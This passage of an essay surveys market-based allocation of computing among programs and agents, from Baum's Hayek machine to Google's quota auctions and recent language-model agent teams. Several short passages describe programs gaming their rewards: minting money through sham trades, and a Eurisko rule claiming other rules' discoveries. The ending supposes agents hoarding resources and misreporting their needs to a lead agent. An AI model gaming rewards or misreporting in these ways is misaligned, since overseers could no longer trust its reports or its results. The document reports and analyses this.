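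*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) applied the idea to processors and memory. Programs would bid for processor time, so an urgent program could pay to go first. They would also pay rent for storage, which would help clear out programs that nothing else uses. Without rent, two programs that refer to each other can stay in memory indefinitely, because each looks as if something still needs it. If both must pay rent and nothing outside the pair pays for their services, they run out of money and the computer can delete them. This works even when the two programs belong to people who don't trust each other.

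A few years later, *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) described a working market for idle time on a network of workstations, in which money served as a form of priority.

### How to pay the program that helped

Markets can also help a designer find out which programs are useful. Suppose 20 programs each make one move in a puzzle, and a reward arrives only after the last move. The designer wants to keep the programs that helped and delete the rest, but the reward doesn't show which ones helped. Computer scientists call this the *credit assignment* problem, and it arises even if all 20 programs have the same owner.

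The computer scientist Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine, an artificial economy of programs. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he found that its prices came to approximate the future reward from using each program. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in which programs buy control of a small world, such as a table with stacks of coloured blocks.

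At each auction, every program works out what it would do and how valuable the result would be. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the program that had control before, then makes its moves. It keeps any reward its moves earn and receives the winning bid at the next auction.

Suppose program A has bought control for 2. B then buys it for 5 and C for 8, and C finishes the puzzle, which pays 10:

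| | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program A** | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Program B** | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| **Program C** | 8 | 10 | 2 |

A had given up control long before the reward arrived, but it earned 3 because it left the blocks in a position that B would pay for. A program that paid 6 for control at that point and did nothing would lose 1, because B would offer only 5. It would lose more if it made the position worse. Programs that grow rich create altered copies of themselves, and the system deletes programs whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

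Baum and Durdanovic attribute the machine's success to strict ownership and conserved money. Everything has an owner, no program can force an owner to sell, and whatever one program pays, another receives. If no program makes losing trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the whole group. Starting from random code, the machine learned to solve almost all block puzzles with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could solve puzzles with stacks of at most eight blocks.

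They also tested the system without these rules. When programs could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving puzzles. For example, if sellers received twice what buyers paid, two programs could get rich by selling control back and forth. When money drained out of the system too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random programs.

In another test, a lottery chose the winner of each auction, with chances proportional to the bids. An owner can normally refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Under the lottery, an owner that bid 8 against a less skilled program's 2 would lose control a fifth of the time. If it faced the same odds at every move, it would keep control for 20 moves in a row only about 1% of the time. The programs in the lottery runs never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

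Unclear ownership also caused problems in earlier systems. In John Holland's classifier systems, the programs that were active when a reward arrived usually shared it, so a program could be rewarded for being active at that moment even if it did harm. Douglas Lenat found that one rule in his program Eurisko gained credit by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made.

A single owner can therefore have a good reason to create property among its programs. But this property is a method of bookkeeping, and it doesn't depend on the programs respecting it, because the auction software decides which program has control. Developers can also assign credit without prices, as they do when they train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. That calculation is hard to extend to a team of agents that exchange text and use outside tools,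 so assigning credit within such teams is still a problem.

### Google's auctions and its central scheduler

Google tried a market for its own computers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six experimental auctions held over several months. Engineering teams received "budget dollars" and used them to trade processors, memory and disk space in different clusters (large groups of linked machines). A program raised the price of anything in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the program took a few minutes to settle the prices.

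Prices rose in crowded clusters, and some large teams sold their space there and moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay because moving would have meant reworking their software. Without the auctions, the company would have had to decide who should move while knowing little about how hard each move would be. The auctions put the teams' scattered knowledge to use, as Hayek said prices do.

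The results are preliminary, though. Google set higher opening prices in crowded clusters, so a planner's decision caused some of the movement. The auction wasn't designed to find the most valuable allocation, and Stokely and colleagues didn't compare the total value of its allocation with what a good planner could have achieved. Some teams learned to profit from price changes between auctions, and Google developed a new budgeting process to discourage hoarding and exaggerated requests.

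Google's cluster manager, Borg, relies mostly on instructions. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how a central controller runs each group of machines, typically about 10,000. Every job has a priority. If an important task needs room, the controller can kill less important ones and put them back in the queue without their owners' agreement.

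The auctions sold quota, which is the right to use a certain amount of computing over a long period. Borg has a different job, deciding which machine runs which task from moment to moment, and it was already several years old in 2009, so it did not replace the auctions. In 2015 quota still had a price, which reflected Google's plans for capacity in each data centre, and quota for important work was more expensive. Many teams bought more than they needed, as insurance against later shortages, so Google oversold low-priority quota to let other work use what they left idle.

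Even the scheduler in Borg, Google's cluster manager, once used something like a price. It combined different resources into a single cost and put each task where it would add the least to the total. Hayek had argued that a single mind running an economy would need numbers of this kind. Google later changed the method because it spread free space across so many machines that large tasks were hard to place.

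Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to run their clusters, grew out of Google's experience with Borg and works in a similar way. Administrators set quotas and priorities, and the scheduler can remove less important work to make room for more important work.

### Why markets stayed rare

Researchers studied automatic pricing of computer time in the late 1960s but soon lost interest. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) explains that most users of shared computers cooperated and most systems had one owner, so the benefits of pricing didn't justify its complexity.

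They thought the case for markets had become stronger on networks such as PlanetLab, where many institutions shared machines for research. Demand there was many times capacity, and no committee could judge every job. But a market would require users to predict their needs and decide, for example, what four hours of processor time was worth to them a week before a conference deadline. With artificial currencies, heavy users also run out of money, others hoard it, and giving credit to new members causes inflation.

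*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes similar trouble in two working auctions, one of them on PlanetLab. Some users couldn't or wouldn't accept the uncertainty of bidding, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price. They also recommended a tax on savings.

Language-model agents could probably handle some of the work of bidding better than busy researchers. An agent could estimate its needs from past runs and answer thousands of questions about which bundles of resources it wanted. But if all the agents have one owner and the same goal, a central scheduler can ask them the same questions and trust the answers, so the owner wouldn't need a market just because the agents bid well.

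General equilibrium theory, the source of the welfare theorem, offers little help in choosing between markets and instructions. Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart (2003) argued that it doesn't justify the common belief that markets are better than other methods of scheduling distributed computers.

Companies still normally use prices to coordinate with each other. Amazon began auctioning spare computing capacity to other firms in 2009. In 2017 it stopped requiring bids and began adjusting prices more gradually, but they still depend on supply and demand. Amazon can take the machines back at about two minutes' notice when it needs the capacity, but customers agree to this in advance in return for a lower price.

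### Teams of language-model agents

AI laboratories have often organised teams of agents under a lead agent. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system where a lead agent divides a question into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines their findings. Anthropic reported that this team scored about 90% higher than a single agent on an internal test. But it also used about 15 times as many tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain probably came from doing more work.

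In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents, teams with a lead agent and teams of equals. On financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts at once, teams with a lead agent scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On tasks that required searching the web, teams of equals scored about 9% higher than a single agent, and teams with a lead agent scored barely higher. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. A lead agent is not always best, even when all the agents have the same goal. But the teams of equals coordinated by talking, not trading, so these results are not evidence for markets.

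*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the Hayek machine with language-model agents. The agents all run on one model and differ in their instructions. Many have a single tool or can write only short answers. As in Baum's version, the winner of each auction pays the previous winner, successful agents produce altered copies, and bankrupt ones disappear. But agents don't choose their bids. The system sets each newcomer's bid slightly above its competitors' so that it gets at least one chance to act.

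On questions about company filings, the economy reached 60%, compared with 50% for a group of agents that debated their answers and 45% for a single agent with all the tools. On a set of mathematics problems, its best run scored 57.0%, above the 51.9% reported for a single unrestricted agent. But its average run scored only 43.9%, so a user who couldn't try several economies and keep the best would do better with the single agent.

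Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each one contributed to the average score on the financial questions:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Full economy** | 52.5% |
| **Without auctions** | 48.0% |
| **Without copying successful agents** | 33.5% |
| **Without new agents that correct past failures** | 26.0% |

Auctions added only 4.5 points, far less than replacing agents did. The payments may matter more than this suggests, because the system uses agents' wealth to decide which ones to copy or delete. But after training, all payments stop and the bids stay fixed, so the bids work as a list of priorities, rather like Borg's. The owner mainly uses the market to find good agents and can do without it afterwards.

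Qi and colleagues argue that a lead agent becomes a bottleneck as a team grows, because all information and decisions have to pass through it. This may be true, but their main comparisons don't include a team with one, so they don't show that bidding works better than having a lead agent.

Teams under a lead agent have the credit problem too. For its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, Moonshot AI trained a lead agent to divide up work but left the subagents unchanged. Its researchers explained that whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. Leaving the subagents unchanged avoided this problem, but it also meant that they couldn't learn from the team's results.

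None of these systems had to deal with agents that wanted different things. Baum's programs competed for money, but they couldn't hide it, refuse deletion or interfere with the auction. The clearest conflicts of interest were among Google's engineers, who bought more quota than they needed even though they all worked for one company. Agents with goals of their own might do the same, and a lead agent that relied on their reports couldn't easily tell which of them needed the machines.
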